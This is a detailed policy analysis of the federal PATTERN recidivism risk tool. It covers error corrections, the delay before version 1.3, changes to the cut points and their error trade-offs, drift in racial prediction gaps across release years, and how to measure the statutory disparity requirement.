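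In January 2021, NIJ correctly expected the corrected tool to be about as accurate as the old one, but the risk level of roughly one person in nine changed. By December, NIJ acknowledged that the AUC is less useful for judging a tool "as used in practice", and it published error rates for the lower and higher risk groups alongside the AUC.

Version 1.3 did make the high level of the violence scale somewhat better at picking out the men it was meant to identify. In the training sample, 35 percent of the men rated high were later arrested for violence, up from 31 percent under version 1.2.

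Fairly ordinary checks uncovered the errors. The consultants compared the code with the written definitions and the score sheets with the developers' numbers, and BOP recalculated scores that staff had already recorded. Someone with only the published reports could have done very little of this checking.

### The wait for version 1.3

The consultants had a provisional set of corrected weights by January 2021, but BOP did not start using corrected weights until May 2022, about sixteen months later.

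The Department seems to have considered moving faster. When NIJ first released the January review, on the 20th, it promised that BOP would reassess all 14,170 people whose level differed under the provisional version. NIJ then replaced that passage with the promise to reassess the 1,745 people affected by misprints. It explained in a footnote that nobody had yet recommended the provisional version to the Attorney General, who had not approved it.

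NIJ still had to consult the review committee and hoped to publish the results by the middle of 2021. That spring, BOP's researchers rebuilt the developers' dataset from more reliable sources. Version 1.3 did not appear until December, and the Attorney General adopted it in April 2022.

There was a reasonable case for some delay. Because the weights depend on one another, BOP could not safely correct them one at a time. If it had adopted the provisional version and later replaced it with one built on better data, some prisoners would probably have changed risk level twice. But until the tool was fixed, NIJ also put off the annual statistical validation that Congress required, and BOP kept using the scores.

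The Federal Public & Community Defenders (2021), who represent federal defendants too poor to hire a lawyer, objected to this in a letter to the Senate that May. "There is no validated risk-assessment tool currently in place at BOP," they wrote. They complained that NIJ had announced the problem "quietly" and that an unknown number of people had the wrong risk level.

The defenders were largely right about validation. The developers had tested version 1.2, but on miscoded data and without the misprints, so nobody had validated the tool BOP was using. The defenders' claim that the number of people affected was unknown was weaker, since the January review had published detailed counts. However, those counts left out hand-scoring errors, which neither the defenders nor the public yet knew about.

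The American Civil Liberties Union called for the Department to suspend PATTERN, mainly because of its racial disparities. WUNC also quoted Melissa Hamilton, a law professor at the University of Surrey, who thought the tool might be worth saving because people deciding by instinct would probably do worse. Without PATTERN's risk levels, BOP would also have had no ordinary way to decide who could use their credits.

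The delay mattered most after January 2022, when BOP began applying time credits on a large scale. By 5 April, more than 6,100 people had moved to supervised release or prerelease custody, while BOP was still using version 1.2-R to set risk levels. That month the Department of Justice called version 1.2-R "not a viable option for continued use" because its weights came from coding errors, which the consultants had reported fifteen months earlier. The Department planned to rescore everyone in May and recalculate their credits, which could help people still in prison whose level had been too high but could not restore time they had already served.

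## How the cut points between risk levels were set and moved

When the Attorney General adopted version 1.3 in April 2022, the Department also changed the scores at which the risk levels begin. It projected that the new cut points alone would move about one in nine men from the higher risk group to the lower one on the general scale.

A PATTERN score is a forecast, so reviewers can check it by waiting to see who reoffends. Setting a cut point means deciding how much risk is acceptable in exchange for letting someone leave prison earlier, and data on reoffending cannot settle that. Congress named four risk levels but did not say what probability of reoffending counts as low, so in 2019 the developers had to choose. Someone has to make the same kind of choice when setting capability thresholds for AI models.

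### Multiples of the average

The developers tied the risk levels to the base rate, the share of people in the data who reoffended. It was 47 percent for general reoffending and 15 percent for violent reoffending. In July 2019 the Department of Justice illustrated the method with an invented scale from −50 to 100 and a base rate of 40 percent. In that example, a score of 5 corresponds to a 20 percent chance of reoffending, half the base rate, so anyone who scores 5 or less is low risk.

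On the actual general recidivism scales, minimum risk ended at a recidivism rate of 10 percent, just under a quarter of the base rate, and low risk ended at 24 percent, about half the base rate. High risk began at 80 percent, about two-thirds above the base rate. Everyone between low and high was medium risk.

Nothing about reoffending makes half the average the right limit for low risk, though multiples like these are easy to explain and look neutral. The limit also depends on the group's average, so someone with a 30 percent chance of reoffending would be low risk in a group where 60 percent reoffend, but well above average in a group where 20 percent do.

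The developers also had to decide whether to use separate averages for men and women or a combined one. In the validation sample, 47 percent of men reoffended but only 31 percent of women. They applied the combined rate to both sexes to avoid rating women too high. A cutoff at half the women's own average would have been about 15 percent, so far fewer women would have counted as low risk. Using one rate makes "low" mean roughly the same thing for men and women. That is a good reason to use it, but it is a judgment about fairness and doesn't follow from the statistics.

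The published results do not quite fit this method. If the low level ended at the score where 24 percent of people reoffend, fewer than 24 percent of the people in it should have reoffended, but 32 percent did. The combined rate for the minimum and low levels was about 23 percent, which is close to 24, so the developers may have applied the multiple to the average rate for everyone below the cut point rather than the rate at the cut point. That would not explain the high level, which supposedly began at the score where 80 percent of people reoffend, although only 73 percent of the people in it did.

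The distinction matters because people just below a line are riskier than the average for their group. In its December 2021 review, the National Institute of Justice reported a regression of reoffending on men's general scores, which amounts to

odds of reoffending = 0.12 × 1.06ˢ,

where s is the score. The consultants first proposed that medium risk should begin at 33 points under version 1.3. At 33 the odds are 0.12 × 6.84 = 0.82, which is a probability of 0.82/1.82, or about 45 percent. The published coefficients are rounded, so this is approximate, but it is nearly twice the 24 percent in the original description. The consultants had designed their cut points to match the earlier ones, so men near the earlier line probably had a similar risk.

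### Fitting the multiples to the shares

The Department changed the scale's items in January 2020, so version 1.2 needed new cut points. The Department kept the method but used different multiples. The table shows them for the general scales, with the share of people at each level. The July 2019 shares come from people released in 2014 and 2015, and the other shares come from people released between 2009 and 2013.

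| Level | Multiple, July 2019 | Multiple, version 1.2 | Share, July 2019 | Share, version 1.2 | Share, version 1.3 as proposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.25 | 0.20 | 20% | 17% | 17% |
| Low | 0.50 | 0.50 | 28% | 29% | 30% |
| Medium | None | None | 17% | 19% | 19% |
| High | 1.66 | 1.50 | 35% | 34% | 34% |

Lowering the high-risk multiple from 1.66 to 1.50 moves the high-risk cut point from about 78 percent to about 71 percent. The share of people at high risk stayed at about a third, although the lower cut point should have raised it, other things being equal.

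The consultants who reviewed the tool wrote in footnote 39 of their December 2021 report that "it appears that the population distributions dictated the base rate multipliers." In other words, the developers, or the officials they worked for, seem to have decided how many people should be at each level and then found multipliers that produced those numbers.

This evidence is circumstantial, and the published shares support the inference only for the general scales. On the violence scales, the multiples went from 0.33, 0.66 and 1.33 to 0.20, 0.50 and 2.00, but the shares changed as well. The share of people at the minimum level fell from 49 percent to 20 percent, and the share at the high level rose from 8 percent to 24 percent. The 1.33 is puzzling, since in July 2019 the Department had described that line as just over twice the base rate. The new items also changed how the scores were spread.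 But for the general scales, the inference fits the Department's own account. In July 2019 it explained that the developers had tested "nearly a dozen" sets of cut points and chosen one that balanced the number of people eligible for early release against public safety. They could hardly have struck that balance without looking at how many people each set made eligible, so the multiples were probably a result of the cut points rather than the reason for them.

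For version 1.3, the consultants openly set the cut points to keep the share of prisoners at each risk level about the same. This was sensible because their job was to correct errors, and the Attorney General had already approved those shares. It also kept the correction separate from the change of policy that came four months later.

### The new cut points of April 2022

The Department of Justice published the new cut points in its April 2022 report. The table compares them with those the consultants proposed in December. The violence scales kept the proposed cut points.

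| Level | Men, proposed | Men, adopted | Women, proposed | Women, adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | −22 to 11 | −22 to 5 | −27 to 10 | −27 to 7 |
| Low | 12 to 32 | 6 to 39 | 11 to 34 | 8 to 38 |
| Medium | 33 to 44 | 40 to 54 | 35 to 51 | 39 to 52 |
| High | 45 to 109 | 55 to 109 | 52 to 102 | 53 to 102 |

BOP never used the proposed cut points for the general scales. It moved directly from the version 1.2-R cut points, under which low risk for men ended at 30 points, to the adopted ones. The National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers' *PATTERN 1.3 Score Sheets* date the change to 7 May 2022.

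The 28-year-old man in the earlier worked example scores 36 under both versions, so he was classified as medium risk on 6 May and low risk the next day. His record and his chance of reoffending (about 49 percent, based on the regression) had not changed. But he could now start to earn time credits at the higher rate, and use them once he met the other conditions.

The Department said it moved the cut points to give more people the chance to earn and use credits, to reduce the effects of racial disparities in the old groupings, and to keep protecting public safety. It expected the share of men in the lower risk group on the general scale to rise from 44.0 to 55.2 percent, and the share of women from 78.3 to 83.2 percent. It also argued that more people would join programmes if they could use the credits, and that this would reduce reoffending.

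None of these reasons explains why the share of men at the minimum level fell from about 16 percent to 10.5 percent. The change doesn't affect time credits, because people at minimum and low risk have the same rights to them. But it could matter if officials use the risk level for other purposes, as they did when choosing people for home confinement during the pandemic.

The high level also shrank, from about 37 percent of men to 22 percent. About 80 percent of the men still in it had reoffended, compared with about 74 percent before. Men who move from high to medium still can't use credits, but they are closer to the level that would let them.

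### The trade between two errors

The reviews before and after the change suggest that it lowered the false positive rate about as much as it raised the false negative rate. For men released in 2014 and 2015, the consultants used their proposed cut points and found a false positive rate of 36 percent and a false negative rate of 21 percent on the general scale. For men released in fiscal year 2019, they used the adopted cut points, and the National Institute of Justice reported in August 2024 a false positive rate of 29 percent and a false negative rate of 30 percent.

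These were different men, though, so the comparison mixes the effect of the cut points with changes in who was leaving prison. The Department's projections allow a cleaner comparison because they apply the new cut points to men released in 2016 and 2017, whom the consultants had already scored under the proposed cut points. The Department did not publish error rates, but they can be calculated from the share of men at each level and how many of them reoffended.

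| Men released in | Cut points | False positive rate | False negative rate | White men in lower group | Black men in lower group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014–15 | Proposed | 36% | 21% | 57% | 29% |
| 2016–17 | Proposed | 35–36% | 20–22% | 56% | 32% |
| 2016–17 | Adopted | 24% | 33% | 65% | 43% |
| 2019 | Adopted | 29% | 30% | 62% | 41% |

On the same releases, the new cut points lowered the false positive rate by about 11 percentage points and raised the false negative rate by about 12. Both changes are larger than those between the 2014–15 and 2019 releases, so comparing only those two reviews understates the effect of the new cut points.

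Out of every 1,000 men released in 2016 and 2017, the proposed cut points would have put about 185 who did not reoffend in the higher risk group and about 100 who did reoffend in the lower one. Under the adopted cut points, the first number falls by 57, to about 128, and the second rises by 55, to about 155. The total number of mistakes is almost the same (285 and 283), so by this count PATTERN was about as accurate after the change as before.

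About half of the men who moved into the lower group therefore went on to reoffend. The Department did not report this figure. It reported that 28.1 percent of all men in the enlarged lower group had reoffended and called this consistent with public safety. It did not add that the rate under the proposed cut points was about 23 percent. The average for the whole group obscures the newcomers' higher rate, because most members were already in the group and have lower scores.

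The Department had better evidence on violence. Of the men at minimum or low risk on the violence scale, 6.9 percent were later arrested for a violent offence. BOP uses the higher of a person's general and violence risk levels, so the new general cut points don't allow anyone above low risk on the violence scale to use credits. This safeguard now affects more people. The violence scale alone kept 1.1 percent of men released in 2014 and 2015 above low risk under the proposed cut points, compared with 4.5 percent of men released in 2019 under the adopted ones. Fewer men therefore became eligible to use credits than would have under the general scale alone.

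The Department also checked the result for people whose offences do not bar them from using credits. Among the men, about 68 percent fell in the lower group on the general scale, and 26.1 percent of that group had reoffended, slightly less than in the full population.

The two errors also have different consequences. A man with a false positive may spend more months in prison because he could not use his credits. Nearly everyone in these data would have left prison anyway, so a false negative does not mean that the new cut points caused a crime. Time credits change when people leave and where they spend the last part of their sentence. The added danger to the public comes mostly from crimes people commit during the months they would otherwise have spent in prison, and the three-year reoffending rate does not measure that. This supports the Department's case, although the Department did not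 make the argument.

Among women released in 2016 and 2017, the new cut points lowered an already low false positive rate from about 12 percent to about 9 percent, and raised the false negative rate from a little under 60 percent to about 66 percent. Even before the change, most women who reoffended had been in the lower group, largely because the developers had applied the same risk standard to both sexes and most women fell below it.

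### How far the gap between Black and white men closed

Between the 2014–15 and 2019 releases, the share of Black men in the lower group on the general scale rose from about 29 to 41 percent, while the share of white men rose from about 57 to 62 percent. The gap narrowed from 28 percentage points to 21, but the new cut points explain only part of that change. The gap had already fallen to 24 percentage points among the 2016–17 releases under the proposed cut points, and applying the adopted cut points to those same men reduced it to 22.

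The Department described the effect in more flattering terms, projecting that the share of Black men in the lower group would grow by 36 percent, against 17 percent for white men. Those figures are correct, but the increase for Black men is larger partly because their share started much lower. The projected gains were 11.5 percentage points for Black men and 9.5 for white men.

The Department also reported that the ratio of the white share to the Black share would fall from 1.76 to 1.42. Its percentages for the new cut points, 65.2 and 43.1, give a ratio of 1.51. The Department made a similar mistake for Native American men, printing a ratio of 1.70 when its percentages give 1.93. Both mistakes make the improvement look larger than it was.

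Whether the racial disparity grew or shrank depends on whether one counts the men in the higher-risk group or the lower-risk group. Under the proposed cut points, 68 percent of Black men and 44 percent of white men released in 2016 and 2017 were in the higher-risk group, so Black men were 1.54 times as likely to be in it. Under the adopted cut points, the shares are 57 and 35 percent, and the ratio rises to 1.64. Several thousand more Black men in these data would qualify as low risk, which benefits each of them, but it is harder to claim that the new cut points did much to reduce the disparity between Black and white men.

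The Department acknowledged that people of different races with the same score still reoffended at different rates, and that moving the cut points could not correct this.

### A policy choice or a convenient result

The April 2022 change can be seen as a value choice that an accountable official made in public. Congress told the Attorney General to classify prisoners and to reduce unwarranted disparities as far as possible. Any cut point misclassifies some people, so choosing one means deciding which mistakes are worse. Someone who wanted only to minimise the total number of mistakes would put the cut point where the chance of reoffending is 50 percent, which is at about 36 points by the regression above. The proposed cut point was 33, where the chance is about 45 percent, and the adopted one is 40, where it is about 55 percent. The proposed cut point leans slightly towards avoiding false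 negatives and the adopted one slightly towards avoiding false positives, and a reasonable person could defend either.

The less charitable view is that the Department wanted more people to qualify and adjusted the measurement until they did. The Heritage Foundation (2020), a conservative think tank, had already warned against making a smaller prison population a goal in itself at the expense of public safety. By contrast, the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, had urged the Department in its comments on the July 2019 version to reduce racial disparities in the final risk levels, which meant changing the outcome and not just making the score more accurate.

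The suspicion has some basis, since more eligibility was the first goal on the Department's list. A man with 39 points is now officially "low risk" although he is slightly more likely than not to reoffend within three years, which is not what most people mean by the term. The new definition also makes trends hard to read. It accounts for most of the rise in the share of men at minimum or low risk, from 43 percent in one review to 52 percent in a later one, but someone who saw only those figures could easily conclude that the prison population had become safer.

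Officials could not responsibly have chosen the 2022 cut points without looking at the outcome first, so the complaint that they looked is weak. The original developers apparently did the same in 2019, and the consultants certainly did in 2021. If looking at the outcome discredits the 2022 cut points, it also discredits the earlier ones, including any that a critic might want to restore.

It matters more whether the Department published enough for others to judge the choice, and on this it did better in 2022 than in 2019. It named its goals, printed the new cut points with the reoffending rate at each level, and showed the expected effect on five racial and ethnic groups, instead of presenting the result as a multiple of the average. But it left out the old and new error rates, the reoffending rate of people whose risk level changed, and the reason for choosing 39 points over, say, 36 or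 42. With some effort, an outsider can work out most of the missing rates from tables in separate reports, but not the reason for the choice.

The Department was also right to leave the scores alone. It could have achieved much the same result by taking points off certain items so that more people scored below 33, but that would have been far harder to detect. Because it changed the cut points openly, anyone can apply the old ones to the new scores and see who gained. A later Attorney General who weighed the two errors differently could change the cut points back, but would have to explain how doing so fits the duty to reduce disparities.

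## How the tool's performance changed from one release year to the next

If men become medium risk at 40 points, a score of 40 should mean roughly the same risk every year. But PATTERN's weights come from people who left prison between October 2008 and September 2013, and what a score means can change over time, which is called drift. Drift can happen because the mix of people in prison changes, the records behind the score change, or people with the same score start to reoffend at a different rate. The yearly reviews contain evidence of all three.

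The consultants have tested version 1.3 on people released in six fiscal years (October to September). They calculated the scores with software and used the same points table each time, so changes from year to year cannot come from new weights or from staff adding up points wrongly.

### Steady accuracy and a growing gap

The table combines three reviews by the National Institute of Justice. The figures for 2014 to 2017 come from the review published in December 2021, those for 2018 from the *2022 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2023), and those for 2019 from the August 2024 review. All the figures are based on the last score before release and on reoffending within three years.

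The gap is the average difference in reoffending between Black and white people with the same score, in percentage points. A negative gap means Black people reoffended less often, so PATTERN overestimated their risk relative to white people's. An asterisk marks a gap small enough to be due to chance.

| Scale | 2014–15 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC: men, general | 0.784 | 0.790 | 0.789 | 0.780 | 0.775 |
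| AUC: men, violent | 0.767 | 0.777 | 0.770 | 0.769 | 0.770 |
| AUC: women, general | 0.773 | 0.768 | 0.780 | 0.779 | 0.776 |
| AUC: women, violent | 0.750 | 0.749 | 0.782 | 0.767 | 0.745 |
| Gap: men, general | −0.5* | −2.1 | −3.0 | −5.0 | −6.6 |
| Gap: men, violent | +5.0 | +4.3 | +4.7 | +3.7 | +4.9 |
| Gap: women, general | −5.8 | −7.1 | −6.4 | −6.9 | −7.9 |
| Gap: women, violent | +1.2 | +2.1 | +0.5* | +1.0* | +1.6 |

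On the men's general scale, the AUC fell by 0.009 between the first and last columns. The decline is probably real, since the margins of error don't overlap, but few people would redesign a tool because of it. Over the same period, the gap grew from 0.5 to 6.6 percentage points.

Among men released in 2019, a Black man's odds of reoffending were 0.71 times those of a white man with the same score. Each point on the scale multiplies the odds by about 1.06, and 1/1.06⁶ is about 0.71, so the gap is equivalent to about six points. A man who has completed no programmes has to complete two to lower his score by six points.

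The other scales did not change in the same way. The gap for Black women on the general scale was already large in 2014–15 and grew by only two points. In every year, Black men reoffended more often than white men with the same score on the violence scale, by four to five points. The AUC of the women's violence scale varied more than the others, but this may be chance, because only 285 of the 5,157 women released in 2019 were later arrested for violence.

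The gap also did not grow steadily for every group. Hispanic men reoffended 2.1 percentage points less often than white men with the same general score in 2014–15, 6.0 points less often in 2018 and 4.3 points less often in 2019. Native American men reoffended 11 to 15 points more often than white men with the same score throughout, with no clear trend.

### Why the AUC missed it

The AUC depends only on rank order, so it would hardly change if every Black man's score were six points too high. Black men would stay in the same order among themselves, and the error could change the order of a Black man and a man from another group only if their scores were close.

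Between 2014–15 and 2019, the general scale's AUC barely changed within each group of men. It went from 0.797 to 0.799 for white men, from 0.756 to 0.753 for Black men and from 0.770 to 0.768 for Hispanic men. Since the scale ranked men within these groups about as well as before, most of the small fall in the overall AUC must have come from comparisons between men in different groups.

The problem is easier to see in the reoffending rates of men in the higher risk group. In the 2014–15 releases, 68 percent of Black men and 66 percent of white men in that group reoffended. The rates were equal in 2016, and by 2019 they were 66 percent for Black men and 72 percent for white men. The cut points changed between these reviews, but the rates for Black and white men can still be compared within each year.

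In the results section of its August 2024 review, the National Institute of Justice wrote that the overprediction for Black men had "continued to worsen". But in the executive summary it said only that evidence of different prediction "remains", and in the discussion it called the results consistent with earlier years. The review gave full figures only for 2019, so a reader had to compare three documents to see that the gap for Black men had more than doubled in two years.

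### Changes in the people and their records

The population leaving federal prison has changed considerably since the developers set the tool's weights. The next table gives the percentage of people with each characteristic, with men and women combined.

| Characteristic | 2009–13 | 2014–15 | 2017 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 26 | 14.3 | 11.5 | 9.2 | 8.2 |
| Violent current offence | 26.1 | 26.6 | 28.7 | 31.3 |
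| 13 or more criminal history points | 13.4 | 14.1 | 15.6 | 17.0 |
| At least one incident report | 26.4 | 32.7 | 36.3 | 39.2 |
| At least one serious incident report | 12.0 | 17.4 | 21.3 | 25.5 |
| At least one completed programme | 46.1 | 53.6 | 54.5 | 55.2 |

The share of released people with an incident report rose by about 10 percentage points between the training sample and the 2017 releases, and the share with a serious one had more than doubled by 2019. But the average general score for men rose only from 35.5 in 2014–15 to 36.6 in 2019. Longer records and more misconduct raised scores, while older age and more programmes lowered them.

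A risk score can remain accurate when the mix of people changes. If the prison population ages, for example, the age item should account for older people reoffending less. The score becomes less accurate when the same entry in someone's record no longer indicates the same risk, which may have happened with incident reports.

Part of the rise in incident reports probably comes from how the consultants chose their samples. They excluded most people who entered prison before September 2006, which removed about 21 percent of the people released between 2009 and 2015 but only about 6 percent of those released in 2019. Someone in the training sample could usually have served no more than seven years, while someone released in 2019 could have served thirteen. People who stay longer have more time to break a rule and to finish a course. One incident report in twelve years also suggests better behaviour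 than one in two years, but both receive the same number of points for the count of incidents.

BOP also codes some records differently from the consultants. When the consultants checked BOP's automated scoring for the 2023 review, they found a discrepancy in the education item. BOP counts people waiting for a place in a high school equivalency course as enrolled, but the model counts them as not enrolled. The National Institute of Justice found that this applied to 9.7 percent of the men and 7.2 percent of the women released in 2018. BOP's coding lowers their general scores by one point for men and three for women. BOP's approach is arguably fairer, since prisoners cannot control a waiting list, but the consultants have not tested it. The discrepancy remained in the August 2024 review.

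BOP had 51 approved programmes to reduce reoffending and 71 productive activities in 2024, according to the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Federal Prisoner Statistics Collected Under the First Step Act, 2025* (2026). That is 13 more than in 2023, but PATTERN still counts the same eleven kinds of programme.

Arrest records may have changed most for Native American people. The National Institute of Justice (NIJ) noted in December 2021 that, until recently, tribal reservations reportedly did not have to report arrests to the national police network. Missing arrests would make some people's criminal histories look too short, which would help explain why PATTERN underestimates their risk. NIJ expected better reporting to correct this slowly. But more complete records would also reveal more arrests after release, so the correction may not be steady. The gap for Native American men was 13.7 points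 in 2014–15 and still 12.5 in 2019.

### Changes in reoffending at the same score

The gap for Black men grew because the relationship between score and reoffending changed. The reviews' distribution tables show that 55.4 percent of the Black men released in 2014–15 reoffended, compared with 40.2 percent of the white men. For 2019 releases, the figures were 50.0 and 43.2 percent, so the difference shrank from 15 percentage points to 7. But Black men released in 2019 still had general scores averaging 13 points higher than those of white men. PATTERN's weights are fixed and come from an earlier period, so they could not reflect this change.

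These rates count arrests and returns to custody, so the change could have at least two explanations. Black men may have committed fewer crimes after release relative to white men, or police and courts may have become less likely to arrest them or send them back to prison for the same conduct. NIJ cautioned in both the 2023 and 2024 reviews that changes in arrest rates by group may have influenced the results. It added that a trend over time could not fully explain the gap for Black women, which already existed in the training sample.

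The gap for Black men did not grow on the violence scale, so the change probably came from arrests for other offences or from returns to custody, where police and courts often have more discretion. This evidence is suggestive at best, since the reviews do not break down the trend by type of offence.

Lower arrest rates during the pandemic could also have affected the last two columns of the table. NIJ discussed the pandemic as a problem for the next review, but people released in 2018 and 2019 were already in their three-year follow-up when it began.

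However, the gap existed before the pandemic. It was already 2.1 points for the 2016 releases, whose follow-up ended by September 2019. The National Institute of Justice also calculated the gap for the 2018 releases using only arrests and returns to custody in the first year after release, which ended by September 2019 for everyone. That gap was 6.9 points, larger than the 5.0 points over three years. The pandemic may have contributed to the further growth between the 2018 and 2019 releases, but the reviews do not give the one-year gap for 2019, which would help to check this.

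The meaning of a risk level can also change for everyone at once. The cut points on the men's violence scale stayed the same, but the share of men at the high level who were later arrested for violence rose from 35.0 percent in 2014–15 to 38.7 percent in 2019. Some of the rise may be because more men at that level had very high scores. The scale's AUC barely changed, from 0.767 to 0.770.

### The delay before each review

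The last people covered by the August 2024 review left prison on 30 September 2019. Their three-year follow-up ended in September 2022, and NIJ published the results almost two years later. By then, BOP had been scoring prisoners with PATTERN for more than four and a half years.

NIJ has taken longer with each release year to analyze and publish the results. After follow-up ended, it took about 15 months for 2017, about 18 months for 2018 and about 23 months for 2019.

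Publishing first-year results separately would give an earlier warning. About three-fifths of the men released in 2019 who reoffended within three years did so in the first year. The general scale predicts first-year reoffending slightly less well than three-year reoffending (an AUC of 0.750 compared with 0.775), partly because the developers fitted it to three-year outcomes. The scale is still accurate enough in the first year to reveal a large gap between groups.

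The first year of follow-up for the 2018 releases ended about four months before BOP began using PATTERN in January 2020. The consultants could not have collected and analysed the arrest records in time to report the 6.9-point gap before then, but they could have reported it long before March 2023, when NIJ published the one-, two- and three-year results together.

A shorter follow-up works less well for rare outcomes. Of the women released in 2019, only 102 were arrested for violence in the first year, too few to compare five racial and ethnic groups. NIJ could publish an early check of the general scales and wait three years to check the violence scales.

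### Testing a tool that is in use

Everyone in the published reviews left prison before PATTERN could influence their sentences. The score may have changed what happened to people released after January 2020, so their reoffending tests the forecast less directly.

Suppose that 59 of every 100 medium-risk men would reoffend if BOP did nothing special, which is about the rate in the 2019 releases. BOP gives people in the higher risk group priority for some programmes. If those programmes prevented ten of the 59 from reoffending, the consultants would find a rate of 49 percent and might conclude that PATTERN overestimated the men's risk. But the forecast would have been right about what would happen without the programmes, and using it to set priorities would have helped lower the rate.

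Time credits could raise or lower the AUC. If leaving prison earlier helps low-risk people settle, fewer of them will reoffend and the AUC will rise, even though the scores are no better. If probation officers catch more of them breaking supervision rules, more will return to custody, which counts as reoffending, and the AUC will fall. A change in the AUC could therefore mean that the tool has become better or worse, or that BOP is treating people differently because of its scores.

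NIJ planned to look next at people released between October 2019 and September 2020. It called them the first "partially-prospective" group, because BOP had scored many of them before release. It warned that the pandemic may have influenced early-release decisions, and that pandemic precautions and the unrest of summer 2020 may have changed policing and arrests.

That group would provide little evidence about time credits, because BOP did not apply them on a large scale until January 2022. The first full fiscal year of releases under large-scale credits ran from October 2022 to September 2023, and its three-year follow-up ended only in September 2026.

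People whose offences bar them from earning credits could serve as a comparison group, because they lived through the same pandemic and changes in policing but credits did not alter their release dates. About 43 percent of the men released in 2019 had such offences. The consultants already calculate separate AUCs for people who are eligible, so they could check whether results for the two groups diverged after 2022. The comparison would be imperfect, since the groups committed different offences and BOP may use scores for other decisions about both, but it would be better than treating every change as a fault in the tool.

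### The missing reviews

NIJ does not appear to have published any review of people released after September 2019. In January 2026, the list on the Bureau of Prisons (BOP) website had one item later than the August 2024 review. That item, dated September 2024 and with almost the same title, covers SPARC-13, the separate system for assessing what help prisoners need. No newer review of PATTERN seems to be public as of December 2026, although BOP still uses the tool.

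The three-year follow-up period cannot explain the gap in publication, because it has now ended for everyone released in fiscal years 2020 through 2023. Even if NIJ had again taken 23 months, its slowest pace so far, it would have published the review of 2020 releases by about August 2025 and the review of 2021 releases a year later. The pandemic makes those results harder to interpret, but NIJ could publish them with a warning about that, as it said it would.

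The Attorney General's separate reports to Congress have stopped as well. The latest one BOP lists is from June 2024. Senator Richard Durbin introduced a bill in December 2025 to extend the reporting period from five years to ten, according to Congress.wiki, a site that tracks legislation. Congress had not acted on the matter as of March 2026, according to GAO.

Extending that period would restore a useful summary for Congress but would not produce a new validation, which the law already requires every year. The latest published results cover people released more than seven years ago. The gap for Black men was still growing then, and the public cannot tell whether it has kept growing.

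## Why the law's demand for racial neutrality could not be fully met

The gap between Black and white men with the same score is only one way to measure whether PATTERN treats racial groups equally. The First Step Act requires the Attorney General to reduce "unwarranted disparities" in reoffending among "similarly classified prisoners", but it doesn't specify how to measure them, and some of the usual measures conflict. NIJ chose one measure, but its consultants have not found a correction that both works for every group and is clearly legal.

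### A duty without a measure

Section 3635 of the *First Step Act of 2018* (U.S. Congress, 2018) defines six terms, including "dyslexia" and "productive activity", but not "disparity" or "unwarranted". The sections on the risk tool refer to "demographic groups" without mentioning race. The phrase "racial and ethnic neutrality" comes from NIJ's reviews.

The wording calls for comparing reoffending rates among people whom the tool classifies alike, so a difference in average scores would not count on its own. But "similarly classified" could mean having the same score, having the same risk level, or falling in the same half of BOP's two-way split. The choice matters, as the table shows for men released in fiscal year 2019. The rates are for the general scale and come from counts that the National Institute of Justice published in August 2024.

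| Classification | Black men who reoffended | White men who reoffended |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 6.7% | 11.8% |
| Low | 29.7% | 32.3% |
| Medium | 55.3% | 63.1% |
| High | 75.6% | 80.4% |
| Lower group (minimum and low) | 27.5% | 25.8% |
| Higher group (medium and high) | 65.6% | 71.6% |

Black men reoffended less often than white men at each of the four levels, but slightly more often in the lower group as a whole. This is because only 10 percent of the Black men in that group were at minimum risk, compared with 32 percent of the white men. An official following the statute could therefore compare the four levels and conclude that PATTERN overestimates Black men's risk throughout, or look only at the lower group and conclude that it slightly underestimates their risk.

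### Average scores and reoffending at the same score

The National Institute of Justice distinguishes "differential impact", where groups are spread differently across the risk levels, from "differential prediction", where people from different groups with the same score reoffend at different rates. It treats only differential prediction as in itself evidence of racial bias.

Among men released in 2019, the average general score was 45.6 for Native Americans, 42.8 for Black men, 33.7 for Hispanic men, 29.8 for white men and 22.9 for Asian men. Much of the difference comes from criminal records. In the lowest criminal history category were 12 percent of Black men and 33 percent of white men. The averages do not show whether any group's scores are too high, because an accurate tool gives higher scores to a group that reoffends more often. Native American men's scores, though the highest on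 average, were still too low relative to white men's, since 72 percent of Native American men reoffended.

Groups can also have similar scores but reoffend at different rates. Black and white women had almost the same average general score (20.5 and 20.3), and about a fifth of each group was rated medium or high risk. (NIJ's text gives those shares as 11 and 5 percent, but these are the figures for the violence scale.) Someone who checked only the scores would find no disparity. Yet 27 percent of the Black women reoffended, compared with 34 percent of the white women, so the scores overstated Black women's risk.

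### Four regressions for each scale

The consultants test for differential prediction by running four logistic regressions on each of the four scales. Each regression estimates how the odds of reoffending depend on one or more facts about a person.

- Model 1 uses only race and ethnicity, with white people as the comparison group.
- Model 2 uses only the PATTERN score.
- Model 3 uses both, so it compares people of different groups who have the same score.
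- Model 4 also lets the difference between groups vary with the score.

The 2019 releases show why Models 1 and 3 can disagree. Black men's odds of reoffending were about 1.32 times white men's overall, but only 0.71 times those of white men with the same score. Black men reoffended more often, but their scores were higher than that difference justified.

If a group reoffends less often than white people with the same score, the tool overpredicts its risk relative to theirs. If the group reoffends more often, the tool underpredicts it. In its December 2021 review, the National Institute of Justice swapped the two terms, then explained them correctly later in the same paragraph.

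The next table gives the Model 3 results for 2019 in percentage points. Negative numbers mean overprediction, and asterisks mark differences that could be due to chance.

| Scale | Black | Hispanic | Native American | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men, general | −6.6 | −4.3 | +12.5 | −9.3 |
| Men, violent | +4.9 | +1.3 | +1.4* | −2.1* |
| Women, general | −7.9 | −4.4 | +11.1 | −9.9* |
| Women, violent | +1.6 | +0.9* | +2.2* | −3.3* |

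The general scales overpredict for Black, Hispanic and Asian people and underpredict for Native Americans. The overprediction for Asian women is large but uncertain, because the data included only 96 of them. The violence scales, however, underpredict for Black people.

The regressions use white people as the benchmark but do not show that white people's scores are right. If Black men were the benchmark, the same results would mean that the general scale underpredicts for white men.

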